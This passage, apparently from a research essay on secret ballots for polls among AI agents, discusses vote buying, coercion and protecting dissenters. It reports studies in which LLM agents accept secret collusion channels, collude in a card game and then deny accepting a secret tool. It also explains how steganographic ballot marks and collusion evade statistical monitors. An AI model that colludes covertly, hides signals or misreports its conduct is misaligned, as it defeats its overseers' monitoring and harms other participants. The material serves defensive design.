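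Their repaired version, CR-Loki, gives each voter a long random credential at registration. To hide abstentions, it adds a ballot to every voter's record in every round, whether or not the voter casts one. For 40 agents and 60 rounds, this means 2,400 ballots and 4,800 re-encryptions, a modest amount of work. But voters have to trust the server more than they would have to trust the officials in the system of Juels and colleagues, because the server sees the credentials unencrypted. CR-Loki also can't help an agent whose operator reads the credential from its memory.

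(The original fake-credential system has a weakness of its own. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis showing that it leaks information when people vote more than once. The repair for that is slower than CR-Loki, but it does not show the credentials to the officials.)

An agent whose operator reads everything would need something like a polling booth. For example, someone other than the operator could load the agent and its memories into sealed hardware, let it vote, and then delete the session without keeping a log. This would let the agent vote in private, but the operator could still tamper with the memories beforehand or rerun the agent from a saved copy.

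### Markets that use sealed hardware

Sealed hardware can also help a vote buyer. Hacking Distributed describes a "Dark DAO", a hidden cartel for buying votes. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is an online group that runs on a blockchain and whose members vote with cryptographic keys. In a Dark DAO, the seller runs the buyer's program inside sealed hardware. The program controls the seller's key and signs only the vote the buyer wants. The buyer's side also runs in sealed hardware, and its attestation shows the seller that payment will follow automatically. Each side can therefore check what the other will do, which removes two of the three usual obstacles to buying votes.

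The cartel can stay hidden until it has enough members to win, and even its founder may not know how many have joined. Hacking Distributed also warns that someone who expects to lose could run a cartel in an opponent's favour to discredit the result.

The technique depends on binding a key to rules, which *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) calls key encumbrance. The sealed program creates the key, so the owner never sees it and cannot keep a copy. The owner can then let a buyer use the key for a particular vote while keeping control of everything else the key can sign. While the buyer has this access, the program refuses to sign a vote for the owner, who might otherwise override the buyer's. *Liquefaction* leaves no direct trace of this arrangement on the blockchain. Several parties could in principle do the same without special hardware by splitting a key among themselves,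 but this would be less practical.

*DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) presented the first working Dark DAO a year earlier. The prototype ran on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that uses Intel's sealed hardware, and bought votes in DAOs on the much larger Ethereum blockchain. It paid sellers only if they voted as directed. A "Lite" version was easier to use but hid less. The researchers do not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because a few large holders control most DAO votes. They argue that the risk grows as voting power spreads out, since a buyer then has to reach many voters.

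In a poll of 40 agents with one vote each, power is spread as evenly as possible, but the coalition has only 12 outsiders to buy and could approach them one at a time. The prototype shows that the mechanism works, though not that agents would join. People seem most likely to be put off by having to give a program control of their key, but that may be quite ordinary for an agent whose keys are already held in software that somebody else runs.

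Fake credentials don't protect against such a market if the real credential goes straight into the buyer's sealed program, because the agent then has no other copy to vote with. The same can happen when agents create their own keys, as in the safer version of BeleniosRF, because nobody checks whether they do so inside the buyer's program.

### Proving that a key is free

An ordinary proof that someone knows a key shows only that they can use it for the task at hand, so a sealed program that signs one approved vote would pass. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger proof, which shows that the holder can use the key without restrictions. An organiser could require this proof from every agent at registration. Once an agent has had unrestricted access to its key, a buyer can never be certain that it didn't keep a copy.

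The drawback is that each voter needs access to special hardware. Kelkar and colleagues offer two methods, one using a trusted execution environment and the other using cryptocurrency-mining chips. They also built an open-source prototype that supports both. For a group of agents in one data centre, the organiser could perhaps provide shared equipment, but the agents would have to trust that equipment with their keys. Trusted execution environments have also had security flaws. A flaw could let a cheater fake the proof, although it would also make a Dark DAO's promises less reliable.

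Proofs of complete knowledge seem to have two further gaps when the voters are AI agents. First, the proof shows that somebody has free use of the key, but that might be the operator rather than the agent. Second, if an agent can vote only once, having free use of the key does not stop it from proving its vote. It could cast the ballot inside sealed hardware and show the buyer an attestation that the server accepted it. If agents can secretly vote again, the attestation is much weaker evidence, because the final vote may have been cast elsewhere with a copy of the key. The proofs are therefore most useful alongside fake credentials or hidden re-voting.

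### Paying agents to stay away

A buyer who can't see how people vote may still be able to see whether they voted. Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, studied turnout in New York from 1870 to 1916 along with newspaper stories about its elections. Around the time the state adopted the secret ballot, newspapers reported less vote buying and more payments for staying home, which buyers could still check.

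Turnout figures alone can't establish that parties paid people not to vote. Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, attributes a fall of about seven percentage points to the secret ballot, but argues that this happened because parties stopped paying for votes they could no longer verify, and many people no longer found it worthwhile to vote. Either explanation would lead to lower turnout, and both could be true. The newspaper stories are more direct evidence of paid abstention, though they show what reporters noticed and chose to print rather than how common it was.

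*Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* presents an economic model of how a vote buyer chooses between paying for votes and paying for abstention. When votes are public, the buyer does best to pay only for votes. When they are secret, it does best to pay lukewarm supporters to turn up and lukewarm opponents to stay away. In the model, secrecy increases the share of people who act against their real preference, and it may make an election cheaper to buy. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that a coalition would approach lukewarm dissenters first.

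Suppose the organiser of the poll of 40 publishes only whether at least five agents object. The coalition could pay five of the nine objectors to abstain, leaving four, so the published answer would be no. If the ballots carry names, as they can with masks or an encrypted total, the coalition can easily check that those five abstained.

One remedy is for the organiser to expect a ballot from every agent and offer "no opinion" as an option. Agents can then stay neutral in secret, and an absence becomes conspicuous. Another is to hide who took part, as the fake-credential system and CR-Loki do. Hiding names may not be enough if the organiser publishes the number of votes. Juels and colleagues give the example of a coercer who knows that 100 other people will vote and orders one person to abstain. If the count includes 101 votes, the coercer knows that the person disobeyed. The organiser of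 a small poll should therefore avoid publishing turnout.

### Forcing random votes and paying for results

A coercer can make opponents vote at random by ordering them to mark the top line of a randomly ordered paper ballot or, in an electronic poll, to submit randomly composed ballot material. If all nine objectors had to vote this way on a yes-or-no question, they would cast 4.5 "yes" votes on average, and the poll would miss its threshold of five half the time. Juels and colleagues' system lets them submit the required ballot with a fake credential and then vote properly with the real one.

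No ballot design can stop a buyer from paying according to the overall result. A coalition could promise a reward to every outsider if fewer than five agents object. It would need no proof of how each agent voted, because the organiser announces the outcome. Brokers in Colombia appear to have used the results of small polling stations in a similar way.

This kind of offer is weaker than buying votes one by one, since an agent can vote "yes" and still collect if enough others give in. Its vote matters only if exactly four of the other eight objectors vote "yes", which has about a 27% chance of happening if each is equally likely to vote either way. In a poll with 100 other objectors and a threshold of 51, the equivalent chance is about 8%. An agent in a small group therefore has much more reason to comply, and even more if it expects copies of its model to decide as it does.

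Larger polls weaken the incentive, but an organiser often can't choose how many agents there are. It can forbid offers to buy votes and give agents a private way to report them. Gat argues that large-scale vote buying tends to become public because so many people have to know about it. An offer based on the overall result has to reach several outsiders to be worth making, and any one of them can report it.

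## Closing the ballot to hidden signals

An agent that has no receipt for its vote may still be able to mark its ballot so that a vote buyer or coercer recognises it among the published ones. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary so that onlookers don't suspect it is there. Members of a coalition could also use steganography to agree on how to vote, even while the organiser reads everything they write. These signals are deliberate, unlike the habits of style that reveal an author by accident.

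### Signing a ballot with a strange ranking

Coercers found ways to identify voters' ballots long before electronic voting. In *On privacy and anonymity in electronic and non electronic voting*, Di Cosmo (2007) describes a technique used in Italy more than twenty years earlier and argues that it would still work in American-style elections. Bernhard and colleagues call it the Italian attack. Before the election, the coercer tells each voter to fill in a different pattern of choices. If officials later publish the individual ballots, the coercer looks for each pattern. If one is missing, the voter assigned to it disobeyed.

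Ranked ballots are especially easy to use for hidden signals. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) explains that a vote buyer can dictate the first one or two places and fill in the rest at random. The top places are the vote the buyer wants, and the order of the rest identifies the ballot.

Suppose the organiser asks the 40 agents to rank ten versions of the rule about rerunning failed jobs, then publishes all 40 rankings without names so that anyone can check the count. The coalition orders one outsider to put the existing rule first and the other nine versions in a particular order. Ten options can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so if the other 11 outsiders ranked them at random, the chance that any of them would match that ranking is about one in 330,000. When the coalition finds the ranking on the list, it knows that the outsider obeyed.

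Shuffling encrypted ballots does not help, because it hides where each ballot came from but not what it contains. Formal definitions of secrecy can also fail to rule out the attack, because they usually make an exception for whatever the result reveals. Di Cosmo notes that voting systems open to the attack would have met some careful definitions.

*Votes Can Be Confidently Bought in Some Ranked Ballot Elections* (Williams, Baltz and Stewart, 2024) examines the risk in instant-runoff elections, where officials repeatedly eliminate the weakest candidate and pass that candidate's votes to the next name on each ballot. In the median election of the 36 studied, voters used almost 98% of the possible rankings, which leaves a buyer few unusual ones. But San Francisco's 2019 election for mayor had six candidates, and the city published very detailed results. In a simulation of that election, more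 than 95% of randomly chosen rankings matched no genuine vote, so a buyer could have recognised them.

Williams and colleagues know of no case of anyone buying votes this way in an instant-runoff election. But they mention a voter in Aspen, Colorado, who found his own ballot in the published results and combined this with other weaknesses to work out how some other people had voted.

A poll of agents is more exposed than a city election because it has so few voters. By the formula in Williams and colleagues, 40 voters ranking four options would leave unused about 34 of the 64 possible full or partial rankings, and with five options, about 287 of 325. The formula assumes that every ranking is equally popular, so the true numbers would be higher.

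### Counting the room for a signal

The number of ways to fill in a ballot limits how much it can signal. Identifying one of 40 agents takes about 5.3 bits, and one of the 12 outsiders about 3.6.

| What the agent submits | Possible forms | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 |
| One choice from five | 5 | 2.3 |
| "Yes" or "no", plus any combination of five reasons | 64 | 6 |
| A full ranking of ten options | 3.6 million | 21.8 |
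| A ranking of ten options with blanks allowed anywhere | 235 million | 27.8 |

The vote itself takes up some of this room. A coalition that demands a "no" uses the only bit on a yes-or-no ballot, leaving none for a mark that identifies the voter. On the ballot with five reasons, a demand for "no" still leaves 32 combinations of reasons, or five bits, enough to give each outsider a different mark. But if the other 11 outsiders filled in the whole ballot at random, there would be a 16% chance that at least one of them matched a given mark by accident. The coalition could reduce this risk by choosing reasons that make little sense together.

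Even if each word of a free-text comment carried only half a bit of hidden signal, 50 words would carry 25 bits, more than a ranking of ten options can. Recent language models can hide short messages in ordinary text. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) cites earlier work in which such messages survived paraphrasing, so an organiser can't rely on rewriting comments to remove the hidden messages.

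An agent can also signal by means other than its answer. If the organiser publishes the time of each ballot to the second and voting lasts an hour, the agent can choose among 3,600 moments, which lets it send 11.8 bits. Choosing whether to vote sends one bit if others can see who voted. Odd spacing or capital letters can send several if the software preserves them. An encrypted ballot contains a random number that the agent picks, which could also carry a message. The re-encrypting server described earlier should remove that message, as long as it posts only the new version of the ballot.

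Colluding agents need much less information to agree on how to vote than to hide a signal in a ballot. The coalition's 28 members only have to choose between "yes" and "no", which takes one bit, and they can send that bit in any message they exchange while working. Limiting what a ballot can contain therefore does little to stop them from coordinating.

### Whether agents use secret channels

Two studies offered agents a private channel, but neither involved a poll or required the agents to disguise their messages. The studies therefore show how willing agents are to communicate secretly, rather than how well they can hide their messages.

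In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents cooperative tasks, such as dividing up software work. In the main experiment, each of 19 models tackled the same problems twice, first with one public channel shared by all the agents, and then with an additional private channel for two randomly chosen agents. The instructions described the private channel neutrally and did not suggest colluding.

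Another model rated the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It did not reliably change what the agents did. The pair's advantage over its teammates, measured relative to the best choices open to each of them, rose by 0.31 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19.

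The paper's abstract calls most of the models prone to collude, which seems too strong. The pair gained some advantage in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would do so by chance. The higher ratings may partly reflect ordinary teamwork, since the simplest version of the scale gives two points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one example from the private channel, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel.

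When the instructions told the pair to maximise its joint reward, ratings rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19 models, compared with two models without that instruction. Even then, some agents planned to collude but did not follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Colluding Kimi-K2 agents gained little even when they could choose their tasks first, and they passed up better choices.

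A coalition may therefore be less effective than it appears from its messages. But a poll organiser shouldn't count on this, because voting "no" together takes hardly any planning, unlike dividing up tasks profitably.

In the second study, *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered 12 models two secret tools in two games. One tool was a private channel to a partner, and the other gave both partners strategic hints. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

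Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused them. When the offer left out the language about unfairness, however, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. When the offer raised ethical concerns, most of the larger models nearly always refused.

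Agents willing to collude sometimes chose partners that refused. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempted alliances went ahead.

The agents that did get a private channel used it to collude in Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff and challenge one another's claims. About 80% of their private messages revealed cards, and about 74% included a promise not to challenge the partner. The colluders' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. These results come from four small models with seven or eight billion parameters, so they may not hold for stronger ones.

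The two studies may differ on whether agents act on their plans because the agents in Liar's Bar were competing, while those in *COLOSSEUM* were supposed to help the whole team. A coalition trying to defeat a poll is also working against others, so Liar's Bar looks like the closer comparison.

Zeng and Rudzicz also found that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, accepted the neutrally worded offer after refusing the openly unfair one. Some later denied accepting it when only their public report was visible, so an organiser should not rely on asking agents whether they have a secret channel.

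### Reducing the room on the ballot

The simplest safeguard is to offer few options. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with Oakland's 2022 mayoral election, in which about 125,000 people voted and could rank five of the ten candidates. Suppose a buyer wanted 1,500 verifiable votes and the city published every ranking, including blanks. The buyer would have to buy about 10,700 votes if voters ranked five candidates, but only 1,501 if they ranked all ten. Williams and colleagues also suggest leaving skipped places out of the published rankings when they don't affect the count.

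When an organiser needs more detail, it can split a long ballot into separate questions. It can ask agents whether they would accept each of ten versions of the rule and publish ten separate totals, instead of asking them to rank the versions. It can do the same with a list of reasons. Nobody then sees the combination of answers that would have served as a signature. From the start, the organiser must count the answers separately, because a dishonest organiser that received whole ballots could pass them to the coalition.

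Splitting prevents the organiser from learning whether the agents that find the rule slow are the same ones that find it unfair. It also doesn't stop the coalition from ordering an outsider to choose an option that nobody else would and then checking that option's total.

Some counting methods need each voter's whole ranking. Bernhard and colleagues explain that this makes the Italian attack hard to prevent in instant-runoff voting. Cryptographers have worked on ways to count such ballots without exposing them, but these may be too slow for large elections. Speed should be less of a problem with 40 voters.

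Jamroga and colleagues designed their method of opening only some ballots partly to defend against signatures, since a missing mark no longer proves that a voter disobeyed. The method does less to stop a willing seller. If the organiser opens 20 of 40 ballots, the seller's mark appears half the time, and the buyer can pay only when it does.

### Hiding when each ballot arrived

Popoveniuc, Kelsey and Leontie (2011), in *On the Privacy Threats of Electronic Poll Books*, studied the devices that officials use to check voters in. If such a device records the order in which people arrive and the voting machine records the order of the ballots, anyone with both lists may be able to match voters to votes. Timestamps make the matching easier. Popoveniuc and colleagues report that it is surprisingly hard to avoid saving this information, for instance in event logs, and even harder to verify that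 nobody has saved it. Agents' operators also keep logs, which add to the problem.

The organiser should hold all the ballots until voting closes, then release them together in random order and without timestamps. In a small poll, one batch is safer than several. If the organiser released ballots in groups of ten, the coalition could submit nine of its own right after an outsider's, then identify the outsider's as the only ballot in that group it hadn't cast.

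If the organiser publishes only an encrypted total, there are no individual votes to release. But the agents may post their encrypted ballots on a public board, and if others can watch it during the vote, the posting times can carry messages. The organiser should keep the board hidden until voting closes. Each agent can then check that its ballot is there.

Batching hides only the timing. It doesn't remove a signature from a ranking or a comment.

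### Keeping agents apart during the vote

An organiser can also suspend message boards, shared files and tools that reach other agents from the moment it reveals the question until the vote closes, so the coalition can't discuss that question. A yes-or-no poll need not interrupt work for long.

Isolation doesn't undo an earlier agreement, such as a plan to answer "no" whenever the organiser asks about objections. It also doesn't stop copies from reaching the same answer without exchanging messages. Isolation works best when the coalition cannot predict the question or needs to react to new information during the vote.

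Alternatively, the organiser could let agents talk but monitor what they say. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion. However, an organiser that reads all the messages also learns more about how each agent is likely to vote, so isolating the agents seems better during the vote itself.

### Why statistical tests can miss a signal

Organisers can look for hidden coordination by testing whether agents' behaviour is more closely connected than it should be. Ghanem proposes combining several such tests. One checks whether an agent's output helps to predict an outcome the agents might be coordinating on, such as which company wins an auction. Another shuffles the agents' identities and checks whether the real pattern stands out from the shuffled ones. Others cover wording, timing and tool use. The paper does not show how well the combination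 works, because its result tables contain placeholder numbers rather than measurements.

Its theoretical argument is more useful. A test can detect a signal only if the signal changes what the observer sees. Ghanem measures that change as ε, which is zero when colluding agents look exactly like innocent ones. If a test has a false-alarm rate of α, its chance of catching the colluders is at most α + √(ε/2). With a false-alarm rate of 1% and an ε of 0.005, no test can catch them more than 6% of the time.

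Across 100 independent observations of the same kind, ε adds up to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%, although an actual test might do much worse. But an organiser that asks each question once will rarely have 100 comparable observations. A coalition can also send less information at a time, since it needs only one bit to agree on a vote.

A secret ballot hides how each agent voted, so the organiser cannot test whether two agents vote alike. Even if the organiser could see the votes, similar answers would not prove collusion, because copies of one model may agree without coordinating. Punishing agents for voting alike would also put honest dissenters at risk.

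Fixed options are a stronger remedy for marked ballots than statistical tests because they leave no room for a mark, so the organiser doesn't have to recognise the coalition's signal. Ghanem similarly argues that strict input formats for tools leave less room for hidden messages than free text does. Statistical tests are more useful for comments and everyday work messages, which agents need to write freely. A suspicious result is a reason to investigate, but a clean one doesn't show that the agents are acting independently.

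## Protecting dissenters from retaliation when secrecy is imperfect

Even if the organiser allows only fixed options, encrypts the votes and stops agents from proving how they voted, the coalition may identify an objector from a leaked log or a revealing total, or by guessing correctly. An objector therefore has to weigh what it could gain by voting honestly against how the coalition might retaliate.

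### The dissenter's calculation

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) models how factory workers decide whether to report a manager. Roughly, a worker speaks up if the expected gain exceeds the chance of being identified times the penalty. The gain includes the satisfaction of speaking up and the hope that something will change.

Suppose an agent expects its objection to save it two hours of waiting for approvals, while retaliation would delay it by ten hours. It should object if doing so adds less than 20 percentage points to its risk of retaliation. Only the added risk counts, because the coalition might punish the agent even if it stayed silent.

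In the poll of 40 agents, where nine of the 12 outsiders object, an exact total makes the coalition 75% sure that any given outsider objected. If one of the nine had voted "no" instead, it would be 67% sure. If the risk of retaliation equals the coalition's suspicion, objecting adds only about eight percentage points to that agent's risk, so it's worth doing. If the coalition were certain to see a record of each vote, objecting would add 100 percentage points.

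The same vote also raises each of the other 11 outsiders' risk by eight percentage points. Across all 12, that amounts to one extra punishment. An agent that cares about the others, perhaps because some are its copies, might stay silent for their sake, unless the others would also gain from changing the rule.

### What the coalition could do to an agent

Other agents could exclude a dissenter from shared work, give it bad reviews, withhold their cooperation or ask its operator to shut it down. These penalties probably matter to an agent mainly because they would stop it from finishing its task.

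The earlier experiments show more about how agents react to the prospect of a penalty than about whether they would impose one. In the fruit-bowl study by Bito and colleagues, the performance review that swayed GPT-5.1 existed only in the model's instructions. The closest evidence on withheld cooperation comes from Del Giudice and colleagues, whose agents split into factions when they could see one another's model families, even though this made the groups less successful. Neither study tested whether agents would punish a colleague for its opinion, or ask for it to be excluded or shut down.

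Retaliation among people is well documented. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) cites research in which people who reported violence by a co-worker lost earnings for at least five years. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a secret blacklist in the British construction industry that named more than 3,000 people, including whistleblowers. More than 40 firms each paid £3,000 a year to use it. The paper also notes that ordinary colleagues may turn on a whistleblower if they think management tacitly approves.

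Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues distinguish hard power, the ability to coerce, from soft power, which is mostly social. An agent usually needs its operator's help to have another agent shut down, and the operator can refuse. But withholding cooperation takes only soft power, which a coalition of 28 already has.

Better anonymity doesn't always help, because the content of a complaint can identify who made it. In most of the cases that Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues reviewed from a British whistleblowing charity, few people knew the information, and sometimes only one did. The agent that worked on the payroll export could be identified the same way if it complained about the export.

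### Letting chance answer for the voter

An objector is safer if an agent that didn't object could have produced the same record. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed a way to achieve this in surveys. Each respondent spins a pointer that lands on one of two groups, then tells the interviewer only whether it landed on their own group. The interviewer never learns where it landed.

Suppose the pointer lands on "objects" 75% of the time and on "does not object" 25% of the time. An objector then says "yes" 75% of the time, and an agent with no objection says "yes" 25% of the time. If nine of 40 agents object, about 36% will say "yes" on average. The organiser subtracts 25 percentage points from that share and divides by 0.5 to recover the true rate of 22.5%.

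This makes the result less precise. Warner calculated that with such a pointer, a survey in which the true rate is 50% needs about 400 people to match the precision of a direct survey of 100 people who all tell the truth. In a poll of 40 agents, the pointer alone would add a standard error of about 14 percentage points, or five to six votes.

The method also depends on respondents following the pointer. An agent with no objection may refuse to say "yes" when the pointer requires it, because a "yes" could bring retaliation. If all such agents refuse, every "yes" identifies a real objector. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, conclude that in theory randomised response is no better than asking directly when people fear retaliation. It did better than direct questioning in their laboratory experiments, but behaviour moved towards the theory's prediction when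 participants could learn from others' experience. Agents that share memories might quickly learn to refuse too.

### Hard garbling

In hard garbling, the voting system records every "yes" as "yes" but changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes", and voters can't choose whether their answers are changed. Any agent with a recorded "yes" can then claim that it answered "no".

Suppose 10% of the agents object and answer "yes", and the system changes a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". On average, 28% of the recorded answers will be "yes". To estimate the true rate of objection, the organiser subtracts 0.2 from the recorded rate and divides by 0.8, which gives (0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.1.

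Garbling protects an objector best when the coalition doesn't already expect it to object. If the coalition thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent objects, a leaked "yes" raises that estimate to 36%. If it starts at 75%, the estimate rises to 94%. The table also shows the standard error that garbling adds in a poll of 40 agents when 10% of them object.

| Share of "no" answers changed | Suspicion after a leaked "yes", starting from 10% | Starting from 75% | Added standard error |
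|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 99.7% | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 36% | 94% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 18% | 86% | 15 points |

Garbling also makes answering "no" less safe, because a "no" has a 20% chance of being recorded as "yes". This further reduces the extra risk of objecting. Suppose the records are certain to leak and the risk of retaliation again equals the coalition's suspicion. Without garbling, objecting would add 100 points to an agent's risk. With garbling, it adds about 29 points if the coalition's initial suspicion is 10%, and 75 points if it is 75%. Part of that reduction comes from increasing the risk to agents that had no objection.

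A standard error of 7.5 points is three votes in a poll of 40, so the estimate could easily be 10% when nobody objects. Boudreau and colleagues describe a more precise version that fixes in advance how many answers are overwritten. In a poll of 40, the system would secretly choose exactly eight agents and record "yes" for them whatever they answered. This reduces the added error to about 2.4 points, or roughly one vote.

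However, a fixed number of changes protects less well against a large coalition. All 28 members know that they answered "no", so if the records leak, they can count how many of the eight changed records are their own and work out how many belong to outsiders. There is about a 4% chance that all eight belong to the coalition, in which case every outsider's record would be accurate. Changing each record independently at random avoids this problem but brings back the larger error.

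The system must also garble the answers before anyone can store the originals. If the organiser's server does the garbling, its logs may contain the true votes. Garbling fails if agents can prove how they voted, because agents who had no objection but were recorded as "yes" could then clear themselves, leaving suspicion on the real dissenters.

Garbling protects individual records, unlike noise added to a published total. If the organiser never receives individual votes, garbling is useful mainly as insurance against a leak.

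### The test with garment workers

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling in a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants owned by a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The survey asked whether a worker's supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to a direct survey and others to hard garbling, which changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes".

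In the direct survey, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. According to the 2023 version of *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, garbling increased reports of threats by 45%, physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%. These increases are based on estimates of the answers workers gave before the system changed any.

The researchers also tried spending more time building trust and not asking for the supervisor's name. Neither clearly increased reporting on its own, so general reassurance doesn't seem to explain the effect of garbling. But workers in the garbling group also heard stronger promises of security than the others, which could explain some of the difference.

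Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) report in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* that they have since replicated the effect in a community survey and a pilot study. They also plan to survey 5,377 workers, keeping the promises as similar as possible and comparing garbling rates of 1% and 20%. If the two rates work equally well, workers may care more about having an excuse than about how convincing it is. To test whether garbling leads people to report things that did not happen, the survey would also ask about fatal accidents at the factory, which the researchers can check against newspaper reports.

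### Whether garbling would work for agents

An AI agent may need a higher garbling rate than a person would, because it can calculate that a 1% rate gives it almost no protection. It may also have less reason to believe that the garbling happens. The workers spoke to interviewers from a respected university institute, whereas an agent may have only a sentence in its instructions, written by an organiser it doesn't trust.

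The factory survey also suited garbling unusually well because reports of harassment were rare. With garbling, an estimated 5.7% of workers reported physical harassment. Someone who saw a leaked "yes" and knew nothing else about the worker could have been only about 23% sure that the worker had really answered "yes". In the poll of 40, a coalition that already knows that nine of the 12 outsiders object could be 94% sure that an outsider's leaked objection was real.

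Garbling looks most promising for large groups of agents in which few are likely to object. Garbling offers outsiders little protection when the coalition already expects most of them to object, and the organiser would then do better to make sure no individual records exist.

### When acting on a complaint exposes its author

A complaint that only the organiser can read may still expose its author if the organiser acts on it. If the organiser reviews the approval rule the day after a private complaint, the coalition can guess that somebody objected and look for the agent with the most reason to complain.

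*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) argues that managers who respond too readily to reports end up receiving none, because each response helps the wrongdoer identify the informant. The organiser therefore has to ignore some complaints, or start some reviews without one, so that a review doesn't prove that an agent complained.

In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) work out how much randomness this takes. They imagine an auditor who receives confidential reports and repeatedly chooses which organisation to investigate. The suspected organisation sees every choice and knows the auditor's method. In the worst case, it also knows about every report except the one it is trying to detect.

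A number called delta measures the leak. Whatever test the organisation uses, its chance of correctly detecting the report can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most delta. If delta is 0.1 and the organisation starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether there was a report, the test can raise that chance to at most 55%.

Suppose an organiser can review one of four rules, and nine agents have complained about the approval rule while nobody has complained about the others. Choosing the rule with the most complaints would always pick the right one, but it would protect a lone complainant very poorly. With no complaints, each rule has a 25% chance of review, and a single complaint about one rule would raise its chance to 100%.

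Richter and Kusner first consider a form of randomised response where the auditor sometimes ignores the complaints and chooses at random. To achieve a delta of 0.1 with four rules, the auditor would have to choose at random at least 87% of the time, so it would pick the approval rule at most 35% of the time. That is barely better than the 25% it would get by always ignoring complaints. The method does badly because it treats a lead of nine complaints like a lead of one, so it has to add enough randomness to hide a single complaint even when the lead is nine.

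Their better method adds noise to the counts instead. The organiser keeps a noisy running count of complaints for each rule, reviews the rule with the highest noisy count, then restarts that rule's count at zero with fresh noise. For a single review with a delta of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about four complaints. One complaint raises a rule's chance of review only from 25% to about 32%, but when the approval rule leads by nine complaints, the organiser picks it at least 83% of the time. The noise has to increase with the number of planned reviews, but only slowly.

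In simulations, this method almost always chose the organisation with the most reports. Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits, and their guarantee assumes that the auditor never leaks the reports. The guarantee also covers only one report at a time. If three copies always complain together, the combined delta is 0.3, and an attacker that starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether they complained could raise that chance to as much as 65%.

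The review must also be broad enough not to identify the complainant. If the organiser reviews how approvals affect the payroll export, the coalition will suspect the payroll agent, however carefully the organiser randomised its choice. Reviewing the whole approval process reveals less. Regular reviews held whether or not anyone complains reveal nothing about complaints, but an urgent problem may have to wait for the next one.

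Because garbled records include false complaints, VoxDev suggests that employers respond with mild measures, such as training or a more thorough annual review, and investigate further before firing a manager. Similarly, a garbled result could justify an organiser of agents reconsidering a rule, but not shutting down the agent that enforces it.

### Releasing complaints together

Many agents might complain if they knew others would too. An escrow lets them complain on that condition. Each agent submits a sealed complaint, and the system opens the complaints only when a set number of agents have complained about the same thing. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 2012 design by Ayres and Unkovic for coordinating reports from several victims.

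The case of film producer Harvey Weinstein shows why this might help. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues recount that his victims rarely spoke out until 2017, when the *New York Times* reported that he had paid off at least eight women. Dozens more then came forward. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues attribute the change to a greater expectation that people would take the accusations seriously, rather than to a new kind of encryption.

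Suppose the escrow opens after five complaints. A complaint can then expose an objector only if at least four others also complain. If each of the other eight objectors has a 50% chance of complaining, at least four complain 64% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, that falls to 19%. An agent that wrongly believes it is the only objector can complain at little risk, because if it were right, the escrow would stay shut. If the escrow does open, retaliation is also harder, since a coalition can more easily do without one colleague's cooperation than five colleagues'.

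Waiting for several complaints can also leave serious ones sealed. According to VoxDev, among the factory teams with at least one complainant, only 17% had a second complainant for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. The true figures may be higher, because some victims probably stayed silent even with garbling, and an escrow might encourage them to report. Even so, a rule requiring two complaints would probably have missed most cases.

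An escrow should work better for a rule that affects every agent, especially if copies react to it the same way. It doesn't help the payroll agent if no other agent saw the export fail. The organiser could also offer a private channel for single complaints, and use noisy counts to decide when to act on the single complaints.

The escrow must keep sealed complaints secret from the organiser, for example by dividing the decryption key among outside trustees. The trustees should count the complaints only at fixed times, because opening them as soon as the fifth complaint arrives would show when the last agent complained. The coalition could also submit four false complaints and wait for a real one to be the fifth needed to open the escrow. The trustees could limit the damage by releasing the complaints without names.

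### Threats to punish everyone

A coalition that can't identify dissenters might threaten to punish all 12 outsiders if any "yes" vote appears. It needs only the published total to carry out that threat, so a secret ballot alone doesn't protect the outsiders.

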